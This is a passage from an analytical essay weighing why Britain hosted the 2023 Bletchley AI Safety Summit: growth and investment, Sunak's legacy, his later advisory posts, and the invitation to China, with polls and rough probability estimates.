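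Sunak presented the summit as part of an industrial strategy in a speech to technology executives, but a prime minister persuaded by the pioneers' warnings would have presented it to them in much the same way. The speech is good evidence that he saw safety and growth as compatible. It is weaker evidence about which he put first, especially since he gave those warnings as his reason for wanting to lead on safety.

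Safety might have brought in business in several ways. The government argued in its white paper that people who don't trust AI won't use it, so reassuring them would increase sales. It also expected an industry to grow up around checking AI systems, much as accountants audit company books, and wanted Britain to lead it. And if the government was going to test the most advanced models, as the companies' June promises of access implied, their developers would have had some reason to keep technical staff nearby. On 26 October, a week before the summit, Sunak (2023) said in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* that by becoming a leader in safe AI, Britain would attract "even more of the new jobs and investment".

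The trust argument is reasonable, but it better supports a focus on the ordinary risks that most of the white paper deals with. A hospital manager deciding whether to buy a diagnostic tool worries that it might miss tumours or leak patients' records. Assurances about biological weapons and loss of control would not help the manager much.

### A world regulator in London

The most ambitious version of the safety pitch was for a global regulator based in London. The Independent's *Sunak to pitch UK as ‘geographical home’ of AI regulation* presented Sunak's Tech Week speech as a bid for one, and a Reuters story carried by ThePrint noted that he made it while promoting London as a tech hub. The commercial reasoning is that companies like to have lawyers, lobbyists and technical staff close to a body that can judge their products, and a city with many such people becomes a more convenient place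 to start the next company.

It is doubtful how far hosting an international watchdog would draw AI companies to London. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the model for Sunak's proposed watchdog, has been based in Vienna since the 1950s, yet Austria has no working nuclear power station. An international body brings officials and conferences to a city, but the industry may stay where its engineers and investors are. A regulator with the power to block a model's release might also have deterred the companies Sunak hoped to attract.

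Some observers thought Sunak was prepared to take that risk. In June the law firm Stephenson Harwood, in *UK's regulatory approach to AI continues to shift* (2023), described his speech as part of a move away from putting innovation first and towards more regulation. But in his October speech he did not repeat the phrase about a home for global regulation. He offered a British safety institute that would test models and make its work available to the world. An institute that cannot block a product suits a government trying to attract AI companies much better than a regulator would, so this smaller bid fits the growth motive quite well.

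### The American companies' London offices

The dates don't support crediting the summit with bringing American AI companies to London. OpenAI (2023) announced its first office outside the United States, in London, on 28 June, three weeks after the government announced the summit and four months before it took place. The company said it was coming for London's talent and technology industry, and it mentioned working with policymakers but not the summit.

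Companies rarely choose a city in three weeks, so OpenAI had probably settled on London before the public knew there would be a summit. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, may have had some warning. Ritchie and colleagues report that he and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind met Sunak in May and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. OpenAI may therefore have influenced the plan for a summit as well as being influenced by it, since a company about to open an office in London had reason to want Britain at the centre of the discussion. The two plans may also have had little to do with each other.

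The Decoder's *OpenAI opens first international office in London* gives another explanation, that the company was placing itself in Europe but outside the EU, which was preparing AI rules. If so, OpenAI was attracted by the light regulation Donelan had described in March, and the summit was not needed to bring it to London.

Anthropic also opened its first London office in 2023, according to *Anthropic Plots Major London Expansion*, but the year alone does not show whether the office opened before or after the June announcement. In October Sunak claimed that all the leading AI companies had chosen Britain for their European headquarters.

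OpenAI and Anthropic both later grew a great deal in London. OpenAI signed its first lease on a London office of its own, with 88,500 square feet, according to Osborne Clarke (2026), the law firm that advised it. Anthropic took space for 800 people, four times its staff there at the time. These expansions came years after the summit and during a much larger boom, so they are very weak evidence of its effects. A letter that the mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive in 2026 to promote the city is more suggestive. According to DIGIT, he offered a "stable, proportionate and pro-innovation environment", which closely resembles the language of the 2023 white paper.

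### Whether safety talk took the place of regulation

A more suspicious account of the growth motive is that ministers talked about future dangers to look active while leaving today's companies alone. This has some logic, since ordering a study seems responsible when the danger is a model nobody has built yet, but seems like stalling when an algorithm is already rejecting job applicants unfairly. By choosing frontier safety, ministers also avoided comparison with the EU's AI Act, since no country yet had a law on that subject.

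The legal scholar Sanchez-Graells (2023) came close to this view. He observed that the biggest developments in British AI regulation were happening outside both the white paper's scheme and existing regulatory regimes, and he wrote of "regulation by Twitter".

Sunak's October speech seems at first to confirm this wish. He warned of terrorists, cyberattacks and loss of control, then said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He called this a point of principle, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He proposed building up the government's ability to test models, so that companies would no longer be "marking their own homework".

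However, ministers had already refused to regulate in March, when they were saying very little about extreme risks, so they evidently didn't need a safety summit to refuse. A prime minister who sincerely feared AI but disliked regulation, as many Conservatives do, would also have given roughly the October speech, so the refusal does little to show whether he believed what he said or was using safety as cover. He had also chosen Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had publicly argued for slowing the race to build more powerful AI, which would make him an odd choice if the prime minister wanted a harmless distraction.

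The argument also depends on people having demanded action, since ministers would otherwise have needed no cover, and its supporters may not want to concede this. Some of the pressure in 2023 came from critics with broader concerns, such as the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, who dismissed the white paper as "toothless exhortation". But some came from people worried about catastrophe. When the Conservative MP Damian Collins told the House of Commons that companies should have to show their systems were safe, he cited an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. If ministers held a safety summit to satisfy such people, those people changed what the government did, even though they didn't get what they asked for. This explanation belongs under "national interest plus safety influence", though it is more cynical than the version in which Sunak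 was frightened.

The summit also worked badly as cover for the government's lack of an AI law, because talking about extreme danger made that lack harder to defend. Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, called Sunak an "inaction man" who had told the public about risks that could end their way of life and then said he would not rush to act. In February 2024 the government accepted that every country would eventually want binding rules for the most capable systems.

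### Talk of extinction in a bid for investment

A government trying to attract an industry doesn't usually warn that the industry's products might kill everyone. Such warnings can frighten customers and encourage voters to demand rules that investors dislike. By the white paper's reasoning, anxious people adopt AI more slowly, and the British were already anxious. In a survey that Stanford HAI reported in 2024, 65% of British respondents said AI products made them nervous, compared with 23% of Japanese respondents.

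AI was unusual, though, because the heads of the leading companies were themselves giving the warnings. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all signed the May statement about the risk of extinction. By taking the statement seriously, Sunak could present his government as one "that gets it", as he said at Tech Week. The warnings also implied that the technology was extraordinarily powerful, which could help a company's valuation. For a minister interested mainly in a few frontier developers, the benefits of some alarm may have outweighed the harm, but the thousands of smaller companies had nothing to gain from it.

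Sunak's choice of words suggests that he saw a disadvantage in talking about extinction. Speaking to the technology industry in June, he referred to "extreme risks" and did not mention extinction. In October, at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, he quoted the extinction statement in full, but then told people not to lose sleep over it and said that he didn't want to be alarmist. He also said that the easy speech, the one he really wanted to give, would have been about AI's opportunities. That remark is weak evidence, because politicians often call their own speeches brave. The difference between the two speeches is somewhat stronger evidence, because if he had thought that mentioning extinction would help attract companies, he would have done so in June.

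The growth explanation doesn't easily explain why the prime minister repeated a warning of human extinction a week before his guests arrived. It better fits a summit about safe and trustworthy AI, with a reassuring tone and plenty of product demonstrations. Perhaps the prime minister felt he couldn't ignore a statement that so many experts had signed, but in that case the experts influenced at least what he said.

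### Predictions from the growth motive

| Fact to explain | What the wish for AI companies predicts | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A summit on AI | A large event on AI, but more likely a conference for companies and investors than a meeting of governments | Weak to moderate |
| Britain as host | Britain hosts, in or near London, and advertises itself | Strong |
| November 2023 | An early date, while AI companies were choosing where to expand; nothing that points to November | Weak |
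| These guests | Heads of the leading AI companies, along with investors and large employers; little need for 27 other governments, or for China | Moderate for the companies, weak for the governments |
| Frontier safety | Investment, adoption and skills; safety as a possible selling point, without much alarm | Weak |

If growth had been Britain's only motive, a reasonable guess is that a summit on investment and growth would have had about a 55% chance. A summit on frontier safety might have had 20%, because Sunak did make the safety pitch, with 15% for ethics, in the form of trustworthy AI, and 10% for development. The rival explanation was earlier given an 80% chance of producing a frontier safety summit, so the likelihood ratio is again 4, and even odds become an 80% chance that safety influence played a part.

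The 20% is half the figure suggested for the wish to bring other countries together, and it would be lower if it were based on the white paper alone. But it applies to a government that wanted only to attract AI companies. Sunak's government had both motives, and a safety summit that brought countries together could still bring some business to London, so 20% is too low for the two motives combined.

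## Sunak's wish for a legacy

Almost any British prime minister in 2023 would have wanted Britain to have a convening role and more AI companies. Sunak's wish for a legacy was personal, but it still counts as part of the national-interest explanation.

A prime minister who expects to lose office soon can hold a summit within months of announcing it and come away with a text that other governments have agreed, but he doesn't have time to wait for productivity to recover. He is also likely to choose a subject for the summit that he enjoys.

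### A prime minister running out of time

Sunak took office in October 2022, the third Conservative prime minister that year, and had to call an election by January 2025. Labour was 16 points ahead when he announced the summit, according to YouGov's *Voting Intention* (2023). Its lead had grown by the time the summit opened and was larger still a week later.

| Poll | Conservatives | Labour | Sunak would be the best prime minister | Keir Starmer would be |
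|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 6–7 June | 26% | 42% | 23% | 30% |
| YouGov, 31 October–1 November | 23% | 44% | 22% | 35% |
| YouGov, 7–8 November | 23% | 47% | 21% | 32% |

Changes of a few points between individual polls mean little. Kellner (2024), in *Is Labour's lead as big as the polls suggest?*, averaged about 400 polls from 14 companies and found that Labour led by 18 points over the year, with hardly any movement. Allowing for undecided voters, he thought the real lead was 13 to 15 points, still enough for a comfortable majority.

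Technology was an obvious place for Sunak to look for an achievement. He had an MBA from Stanford, in Silicon Valley, and had worked at Goldman Sachs and in investment funds, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. He also saw the new AI systems early. On 13 February 2023, OpenAI showed him a model that could handle images as well as text. The *Advice Letter* (2025) from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which vetted former ministers' new jobs, records the meeting.

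### What commentators suspected

Josh Self, the editor of Politics.co.uk, made the case for a legacy motive in *After the AI summit, Rishi Sunak has a potential legacy to cite* (2023). He thought a prime minister so far behind in the polls could be forgiven for looking beyond the election, and that people might otherwise remember Sunak as a slightly steadier successor to Boris Johnson and Liz Truss. He suggested that Theresa May was also thinking of her legacy when she committed Britain to net zero carbon emissions by 2050.

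Others thought Sunak was looking for a job. In The New World's *Here's why Rishi Sunak is REALLY talking about the dangers of AI*, published a week before the summit, a columnist compared him with a manager who expects to be made redundant and updates his online CV. The columnist predicted that Sunak would lose the election and end up in a large glass office in Silicon Valley, talking about AI. According to the writer Calum Chace, Labour politicians were making the same accusation. Gill suspected both motives, writing that Sunak had "one eye on his legacy" and perhaps another on his future.

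Wanting to be remembered well would have given Sunak a reason to care whether the summit achieved anything. The accusation that he wanted a job doesn't imply this, because he would only have had to impress employers.

### Speed, venue and Sunak's personal role

The legacy motive explains the hurry fairly well. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, Gill (2023) noted that Britain was calling an international meeting before it had a clear policy of its own, and thought that the search for a legacy could be the reason. Competition with the G7 and the EU and fear of AI would also have made Britain hurry, but the election gave Sunak a deadline. It was a loose one, since a summit in the spring of 2024 would also have met it.

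Sunak's wish for a legacy explains his personal role even better. The Cabinet Office told ACOBA that he had been the "main driving force" for the summit. The science department led the work, so if the government had wanted only to bring the participants together, the science secretary could have been its public face. Sunak instead made the main speech beforehand, asked other leaders for support and chaired the closing discussion between governments and companies.

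The venue is also consistent with a wish for a legacy, though it would have suited any British government that wanted to show off the country's history. Sunak told delegates that Bletchley's wartime history made it the most fitting place to meet. He later said he hoped Bletchley Park had helped attract the technology executives, and admitted that he had hardly looked round it himself before the summit.

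On the evening the summit closed, Sunak interviewed Elon Musk for 50 minutes at Lancaster House in London, before an audience of business leaders. Hours earlier, Musk had posted a cartoon mocking politicians who claimed to take AI risk seriously (Henshall, 2023, *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs*). On stage he was friendlier, and said the summit would "go down in history as being very important". He predicted that AI would eventually do every job. Sunak replied that work gives people purpose.

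Much of the press disliked the interview. The New Statesman, a political magazine, called it "fawning" and reported that Musk's platform X had exclusive broadcast rights, while journalists sat at the back and could not ask questions. Gill thought an outsider might see the spectacle as devaluing the prime minister's office.

Sunak's interview with Musk seems to offer little to a government that wanted only to convene other countries. The New Statesman mentioned the theory that it was a job interview but preferred the theory that Sunak hoped Musk would use X to stir up Conservative voters, as a friendly newspaper owner might. Sunak may also have had a business motive. The London Economic reported that he talked about bringing Silicon Valley's entrepreneurial culture to Britain, which was already part of his pitch to companies. Musk had also been warning for nearly a decade that AI might threaten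 humanity's survival, and a prime minister who shared that fear might have wanted to interview him for that reason. Sunak had chosen the summit's subject long before the interview, so the interview is very little evidence of why he chose it.

### Other ways to be remembered

A politician can find few themes grander than saving humanity from a dangerous technology. Chace thought the summit's lasting legacy would be breaking a taboo against national leaders talking about AI as an existential risk.

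Sunak could have chosen another grand theme for the summit, and he listed several in his October speech. He said AI could help to achieve nuclear fusion, end world hunger, treat dementia and produce cancer vaccines. He also announced £100 million for using AI against previously incurable diseases, the same sum he had given the safety taskforce. A summit on AI and medicine would have suited a man who called himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology. Google DeepMind, whose AlphaFold system had predicted the structures of nearly all known proteins, would have been an ideal partner. Such a summit could also have produced a declaration and a photograph of world leaders, without drawing accusations that he was scaring people.

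Gill thought Sunak would have been pleased with the television coverage of Bletchley, which was mostly about driverless cars and possible cures for cancer. If he wanted that kind of publicity, a summit on AI safety was an indirect way to get it.

Reviving growth was a less promising legacy for Sunak. Voters would have judged him by their wages, which no summit could raise before an election. But a government could claim some success on AI as soon as other countries acknowledged its dangers.

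A prime minister who wants a legacy can seek it in almost any issue. May chose climate change, and in October 2023 Sunak himself proposed raising the legal age for buying tobacco by a year every year, so that today's children could never legally buy it. The wish for a legacy can explain why a prime minister in his position would attempt something memorable, but not why it would be about losing control of AI.

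The legacy motive also depends on what Sunak believed. Gill warned that it would not help Sunak's legacy if people later decided he had over-reacted. If Sunak had thought the talk of extinction was nonsense, he would have had good reason not to stake his reputation on it, so frontier safety was attractive as a legacy mainly if he thought the danger might prove real. He was not an AI researcher, so he would have had to get that belief largely from people who were. The wish for a legacy therefore explains the summit best in combination with the influence of people worried about AI safety.

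Sunak could have hosted the summit without believing any of it. Perhaps he wanted only a few days as a statesman alongside Kamala Harris and Ursula von der Leyen, and didn't mind what later generations thought. If so, he was seeking publicity more than a legacy, and a medical summit would have brought him publicity with less risk.

### Evidence that he meant it

Gill himself thought that Sunak "should also be taken at his word", particularly since the summit was "hardly likely to be a significant vote-winner". Polling supports his point about votes. In YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, only 18% of Britons said their first thought about AI was the risk to humanity's survival, while 50% thought first of everyday matters such as jobs. The figures had been essentially the same in May, so Sunak's advisers could have known this before he announced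 the summit.

PoliticsHome's *Public Supports AI Safety Summit* reported a Savanta survey of 2,060 people in which 76% thought it important that Britain held the summit. But only 18% wanted the government to concentrate more on AI's risks than on its opportunities, while 25% wanted the reverse and 46% wanted equal attention to both. Respondents worried most about crime and online safety (73%) and jobs (70%), so a prime minister chasing votes could have held a summit on AI fraud and employment. However, when Savanta asked which of six kinds of harm Britain should most take up with other countries, national security was the most common choice, at 31%. Frontier safety was therefore a reasonable choice electorally, though not the best one.

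The argument that the summit would bring few votes counts against the theory that Sunak held it to win the election, but not against the theory that he wanted a legacy. Politicians tend to think about their legacy when they no longer expect to win, so a project that brings few votes is what one would expect from a prime minister with that motive.

Sunak's enthusiasm for technology was real. The New Statesman called talking to entrepreneurs his "happy place". After leaving office he told the journalist Francis Elliott that he wished he had done more to prepare voters for AI, and he had been building an AI tool to summarise podcasts. But his fascination with AI did not mean he feared it, and it might well have led him to prefer a summit on its benefits.

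### How Sunak has since explained the summit

Sunak gave his fullest account of what inspired the summit in May 2026, when Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, interviewed him for *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of Smith's podcast Tools and Weapons. Sunak said he had already wanted Britain to be well placed in AI, but that the summit came from "a particular moment", his May 2023 meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They told him the technology was improving faster than they had expected and brought risks he would have to deal with while in office. He said he thought about it overnight and told his staff the next day, "We need to do something about this." Some people in government doubted they could organise a global summit in six months.

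Sunak says that he had national ambitions as prime minister and that the warnings then moved him to act. If this is accurate, it is strong evidence that safety concerns helped produce the summit alongside national interest.

But Sunak has an interest in telling the story this way. The summit is one of the things he most wants to be remembered for, and a story of sudden alarm and decisive action makes him look good. Two companies also employ him as an adviser. He told the story to the president of one, and Dario Amodei, one of the three visitors who impressed him, runs the other. He was recalling events from three years earlier, and dated his decision only loosely, to "early '23". The government's technology strategy had proposed international talks on AI risk that March, so the idea can't have begun entirely in that meeting.

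Sunak linked the companies' warnings to his own actions in a speech in October 2023, almost two years before either company employed him. He said that when so many of the biggest developers warned of these risks, leaders had "a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act". He therefore didn't invent the link to please later employers. But a prime minister using the warnings as a pretext might have said the same, so the speech is better evidence that his story has been consistent than that it is true.

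He had given a shorter explanation in Delhi on 19 February 2026, at the summit India was hosting. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Rishi Sunak* (2026), he said that governments at Bletchley had wanted AI to benefit people everywhere, and had started with safety because they could see new dangers to avoid. He spent most of the speech on farming, health and education, and urged countries to "adopt, adopt, adopt". He also called Bletchley the first "AI leaders summit", leaving out the word "safety". This is weak evidence that he had lost interest in frontier safety, because speakers adapt to their hosts and India's summit was not about that subject.

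Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, thought Sunak's view had "softened considerably". He had told her at a Bloomberg conference in November 2025 that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate", because companies were cooperating well with the researchers in London who tested their models. The change was smaller than Olson suggests, since Sunak had also declined to regulate in 2023, when he described his position as not rushing.

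By May 2026 he had moved the other way. Anthropic had limited the release of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and Sunak told Smith that governments probably couldn't rely on an "ad hoc approach" any longer. At a minimum, he wanted developers of frontier models to submit them to an independent expert body. His opinion of regulation has therefore shifted with events, while his support for testing has hardly changed since 2023. That consistency is slight evidence that he is sincere, but Sunak founded the testing institute and would want to defend it in any case.

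His present work may also affect his memory of 2023. Fortune (2026) quoted him in March as saying that his work with "the two technology companies" had left him even more convinced of how quickly AI would change things. He may therefore remember being more certain of AI's importance in 2023 than he was.

### The posts at Microsoft and Anthropic

Sunak's appointments as a paid, part-time senior adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic became public in October 2025, about 15 months after he left office. The columnist who had predicted that he would make a career of talking about AI was arguably partly right.

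Sunak told the committee that he would give his pay from both jobs to the Richmond Project, a charity he set up with his wife. The committee imposed conditions that last until two years after he stopped being prime minister. He may not lobby the British government for either company, start contact with it on their behalf, or advise them on bids for government contracts. He may give only general advice on strategy, economics and geopolitics that doesn't conflict with his time in office, and may not use privileged information.

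According to ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025), the committee did not think the Anthropic job could reasonably be seen as a reward for what Sunak had done as prime minister. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specific to Anthropic, and Sunak said the company had approached him only after he stepped down as leader of the opposition in November 2024. But the committee accepted that some of his policies could be seen as benefiting a company such as Anthropic. In Microsoft's case, he had announced its £2.5 billion investment in Britain in the same month as the summit, but his government had also passed a competition law that could hurt the company.

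The committee was assessing conflicts of interest, not Sunak's hopes in 2023, and it relied partly on his own statements. Its findings make a bargain unlikely, but he could still have privately hoped that prominence in AI would be useful later. Giving away the salary weakens the suspicion that money motivated him, though the posts also bring influence and interesting company.

Even so, the jobs are weak evidence about his motives. AI companies would want to hire a former prime minister with a background in finance and technology whether he had held the summit out of fear, ambition or both. Suppose, with invented figures, that he had a 50% chance of such an offer if he was seeking one in 2023 and a 40% chance if he wasn't. The likelihood ratio would be 1.25, too low to change anyone's opinion much. His earlier appointments don't suggest he was heading straight for Silicon Valley either. ACOBA's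 *Sunak, Rishi* lists a speakers' agency, two university posts, the charity and Goldman Sachs before the AI companies.

A wish for such a job also would not explain why the summit was about AI safety, since companies that sell AI might have been more grateful for a summit on how to use it.

### What a legacy-seeker would have organised

| Fact to explain | What the wish for a legacy predicts | Strength |
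|---|---|---|
| A summit on AI | A quick, visible achievement that people associate with Sunak; AI suits his interests, but a reform at home might do as well | Moderate |
| Britain as host | Britain hosts, and the prime minister takes the leading part himself | Strong |
| November 2023 | Any date comfortably before an election due by January 2025 | Moderate |
| These guests | World leaders and famous company heads, Musk included; less need for researchers and officials | Moderate |
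| Frontier safety | A grand theme, which could be danger or disease; danger only if he thinks that later generations will take it seriously | Weak to moderate |

If legacy had been Sunak's only motive, the summit might have had a 35% chance of being about frontier safety, 40% investment and growth (including AI in medicine), 15% development and 10% ethics. If safety influence also played a part, the chance of frontier safety is put at 80%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 2.3, which turns even odds into a 70% chance that there was such influence. The 35% is a generous estimate because it assumes that Sunak already thought the danger might be real. It would be far lower if nobody had persuaded him of that.

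## The offer to stand between the United States and China

The last of Britain's four aims was to become the place where the United States and China could talk. The two countries were far ahead of everyone else in AI and distrusted each other. Bringing them together could also help a prime minister who wanted to be remembered as a statesman.

The argument for Britain as a go-between rested largely on the lack of other candidates. China belongs to neither the OECD nor the G7, and American officials would probably have left it out of any meeting they called. The UN includes both countries but moves slowly. Britain was a close American ally with AI companies of its own, so American officials could trust it with the agenda, and Chinese officials might accept an invitation from London that they would have refused from the White House. Chatham House thought Britain was trying to broker between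 the United States, China, the EU and the technology companies. A year after the summit, Singer (2024) judged in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI’s Frontier* that Britain had been well placed to act as a "bridge between Washington and Beijing".

Britain was hardly neutral, though. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) notes that Britain had barred the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G networks and joined its allies in blaming Chinese state-backed hackers for the 2021 attack on Microsoft's email servers. In 2022 the heads of the British and American security services had appeared together to warn about China's technical capabilities. Switzerland or Singapore would have been a more natural go-between. Britain's advantage was the Americans' trust, which also limited how much it could offer China.

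### When Britain decided to invite China

When the UK government announced the summit on 7 June, it promised that "key countries" would attend but named none of them. It also said Sunak would stress the importance of "likeminded allies" in building a framework for safe AI. Sunak spoke of a gathering open to like-minded countries, according to Hughes (2023), in *China invited to Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row*, and reporters took this to exclude China, although the announcement didn't strictly rule it out.

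Much of the pressure to invite China that summer came from people worried about AI safety. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, held a workshop on the summit without government involvement. Garfinkel and Heim report in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* that several participants thought the summit might be the only chance to include China in useful talks, because Chinese leaders would be less likely to accept rules that other countries had already written. One participant disagreed, expecting China's presence to make the meeting less productive.

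The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told O'Callaghan in August that the summit could be a turning point if China came (*Rishi Sunak told success of global AI summit rests on China's attendance*, 2023). If Britain left China out, he said, Chinese leaders might conclude that the West wanted to use AI as a weapon against them.

The government still hadn't published a guest list. *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023), issued by the law firm Akin Gump on 10 August, listed China's participation among the unanswered questions. James Cleverly went to Beijing at the end of that month, the first visit by a British foreign secretary in five years. In September Bradford (2023), the legal scholar who coined the term "Brussels effect", thought the biggest decision officials still had to make was whether to invite China or hold a narrower meeting of the G7 and other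 democracies. Cleverly confirmed the invitation on 19 September, more than three months after Sunak had announced the summit.

Ministers may have decided earlier than they said. Clifford told MPs a week after the summit that "we made a decision early on" to make the first day broad and to include China fully (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). "Early on" is hard to date, because the same evidence shows that he had joined the science department only ten weeks before, at about the end of August, and he could easily have meant early in his own work on the summit. He also said that he had worked a good deal with the Chinese government during the summer's preparations, so there were probably contacts before Cleverly's statement.

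The other signs of an earlier plan are indirect. The technology strategy of March 2023 had promised an "inclusive" dialogue on AI risk, and that month's foreign policy review left room for "open, constructive and predictable relations" with China. In June Sunak also proposed a global watchdog modelled on the nuclear agency, which would have been of little use if the second-largest AI power stayed outside it. If ministers did have China in mind from the beginning and kept quiet until Washington agreed, "likeminded allies" was a clumsy choice of words, since it was bound to cause embarrassment later. In September reporters asked Sunak's spokesman whether China was like-minded. He replied that China was an authoritarian country and a significant challenge, and that Britain engaged with it only when this served the British public.

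### What the order of events implies

The government announced a summit on AI safety in June and, as far as outsiders could tell, was still deciding in August whether to invite China. If that is right, the government can't have chosen the subject out of a wish to bring China and the United States together. That wish may still have influenced the details, since officials didn't publish the summit's objectives until September.

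The focus on safety did make China's invitation much easier to defend. City AM's *UK minister* reports that the minister for AI, whom it calls Lord Berry, said in the week of the summit that delegates would be discussing "the safety of our species" and absolutely not innovations in AI, which Britain would share only with its allies. The science department made a similar argument in a written answer on 17 October, published in UK Parliament's *China* (2023). It told MPs that inviting China was "in our national interest" because the risks of frontier AI crossed borders and Britain could not protect its public while excluding a leading AI country.

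Neither defence would have worked for a summit on investment and growth. A minister who invited Chinese officials to discuss computing power and skills would have had to explain why Britain was helping a rival.

The written answer also shows that "national interest" has two meanings in this dispute. Protecting the public from a dangerous technology is in Britain's interest, but a government acts for that reason only if it believes the technology is dangerous. The national-interest explanation is about prestige, business and influence, which a government can want without believing in the danger. When ministers called the invitation a matter of national interest, they gave a reason that fits the safety-influence explanation at least as well as the national-interest one.

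### Objections in the Conservative Party

The invitation came at a bad time. The public had learned earlier in September that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act. He said he was innocent, but Conservative critics of China were already angry.

Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to him on 26 October to ask him to reconsider inviting China. City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules* quotes her letter as saying that China's rulers saw AI as a means of state control and that nobody could expect them to keep to an agreement. She thought the reasons for removing Huawei should have settled the matter. *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reports that Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, said the government's position smelled of appeasement. But in PoliticsHome's *Key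 Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government’s AI Safety Summit*, he said he could see why the government wanted to bring everybody together to set some rules.

Not all of China's critics opposed the invitation. Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who had pushed for a tougher policy towards Beijing, told Forrest and Devlin that it was broadly good news. He saw a risk that Chinese officials would find out what everyone else was doing and then go their own way, but he didn't want to exclude them before the conversation had started.

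Sunak answered his critics in his speech that day, saying there could be "no serious strategy" for AI without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers, and that inviting China might not have been easy but was right. A summit of allies would have spared him trouble in a party he already struggled to control, so the row is some evidence that he cared about having China there, though it doesn't show why. Someone afraid of AI would accept the trouble because a dangerous Chinese model could harm Britain too. But a host who wanted prestige might well have accepted a quarrel with Truss as well, since several G7 leaders were staying away and China's presence, as Chatham House pointed out, would help Britain assert its role in AI governance.

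### How Washington and other allies reacted

American officials' views before the summit are hard to establish. Japan, the United States and the EU all resisted China's involvement, according to Sumability's *China expected at UK AI summit despite pushback from allies*, a brief summary of a Politico report. The summary doesn't explain how strongly each objected or whether any threatened to stay away. An EU official told PoliticsHome that Britain could invite whomever it wanted, but had some reservations about how deep a conversation was possible with a country that saw the technology so differently. Ciaran Martin, writing for the Blavatnik School of Government, called the invitation "a very big call" and presumed Sunak had secured American consent.

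Martin's presumption is probably right, since Kamala Harris came and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, shared a stage with the Chinese delegate. But the Americans did nothing to make the invitation easier for China to accept. Henshall (2023) recounts in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* that Raimondo's department tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China on 17 October, and that China's foreign ministry accused it of violating the principles of competition. Chatham House thought that Chinese officials, who had already accepted, were leaving themselves the option of withdrawing at the last minute. Sunak said he couldn't be completely certain they would come. A go-between with real influence might have persuaded the Americans to delay the new restrictions by a fortnight.

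### What China's delegation said and signed

Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session on the first day, and China joined the United States in agreeing to the Bletchley Declaration. Wu called for more dialogue on AI safety but also raised two subjects that the US government would rather have avoided. He said that all nations have the right to develop and use AI, which Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, took as an allusion to the chip restrictions. He also defended open release, in which developers let anyone download and adapt a model. Chinese companies benefited from this, while some people in the West had begun to worry that it would give dangerous models to people who would misuse them.

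Another Chinese delegate, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sounded much closer to the British hosts than Wu did. He chaired the discussion of unpredictable advances in frontier AI. According to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*, he reported his group's concern that openly releasing large models might be a major risk, and proposed an international network of AI safety institutes.

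On the second day the British divided the delegates. The science secretary, Michelle Donelan, chaired a meeting for ministers from all 28 countries, where they agreed to the "State of the Science" report. Sunak chaired a separate session with leading companies and "like-minded" countries, which produced the agreement on testing models. Wu attended the ministers' meeting but was missing from the official photograph and the public handshakes. The press did not learn he had been there until his ministry said so the following day, according to *China took part in leaders AI meeting* (2023), a Reuters report.

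Reuters also reported that the ministry declined to say why China had not backed the testing agreement. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that there had been no disagreement, because the British had always intended to hold that session without China. He said Western AI companies didn't serve customers in China and Chinese ones didn't serve customers outside it, so each side could test its own. He also said the testing was intrusive and needed countries with aligned values and a history of security cooperation. His account fits the Guardian's report in September that Sunak was considering keeping Chinese officials out of half the summit. The Chinese academic Qin An complained to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that Western countries were forming a "small circle" of allies.

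Britain was therefore a go-between for the declaration and an American ally for the testing agreement. It kept the testing talks, the most practical business, for its allies. This was sensible security policy, but it suggests that mediating between Washington and Beijing was a fairly low priority. A government that wanted above all to bring the two powers together would have tried to include both in the testing talks, perhaps with a milder text.

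### Shared danger as common ground

Defenders of the national-interest explanation have a good reply to the argument from dates. If Sunak or his officials privately hoped from the start to bring China in, they would have needed a subject that both powers could discuss. Trade was impossible while the United States was restricting chip sales, and human rights would have turned the meeting into a dispute about surveillance in China. Military AI was also unsuitable, and the Labour MP Darren Jones predicted in UKTN's *UK summit is first step on long road to global AI safety* that it would be off the agenda if China came. Frontier safety was one of the few subjects left, because neither government wants terrorists to build a biological weapon or an AI system to escape control, whichever country made it. Most of the dangers also lay in the future, so neither side had to give up anything it already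 had.

Singer argues that rivals can cooperate where their interests clearly align, even when they have little trust in each other. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gave Henshall the example of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported during the Cold War.

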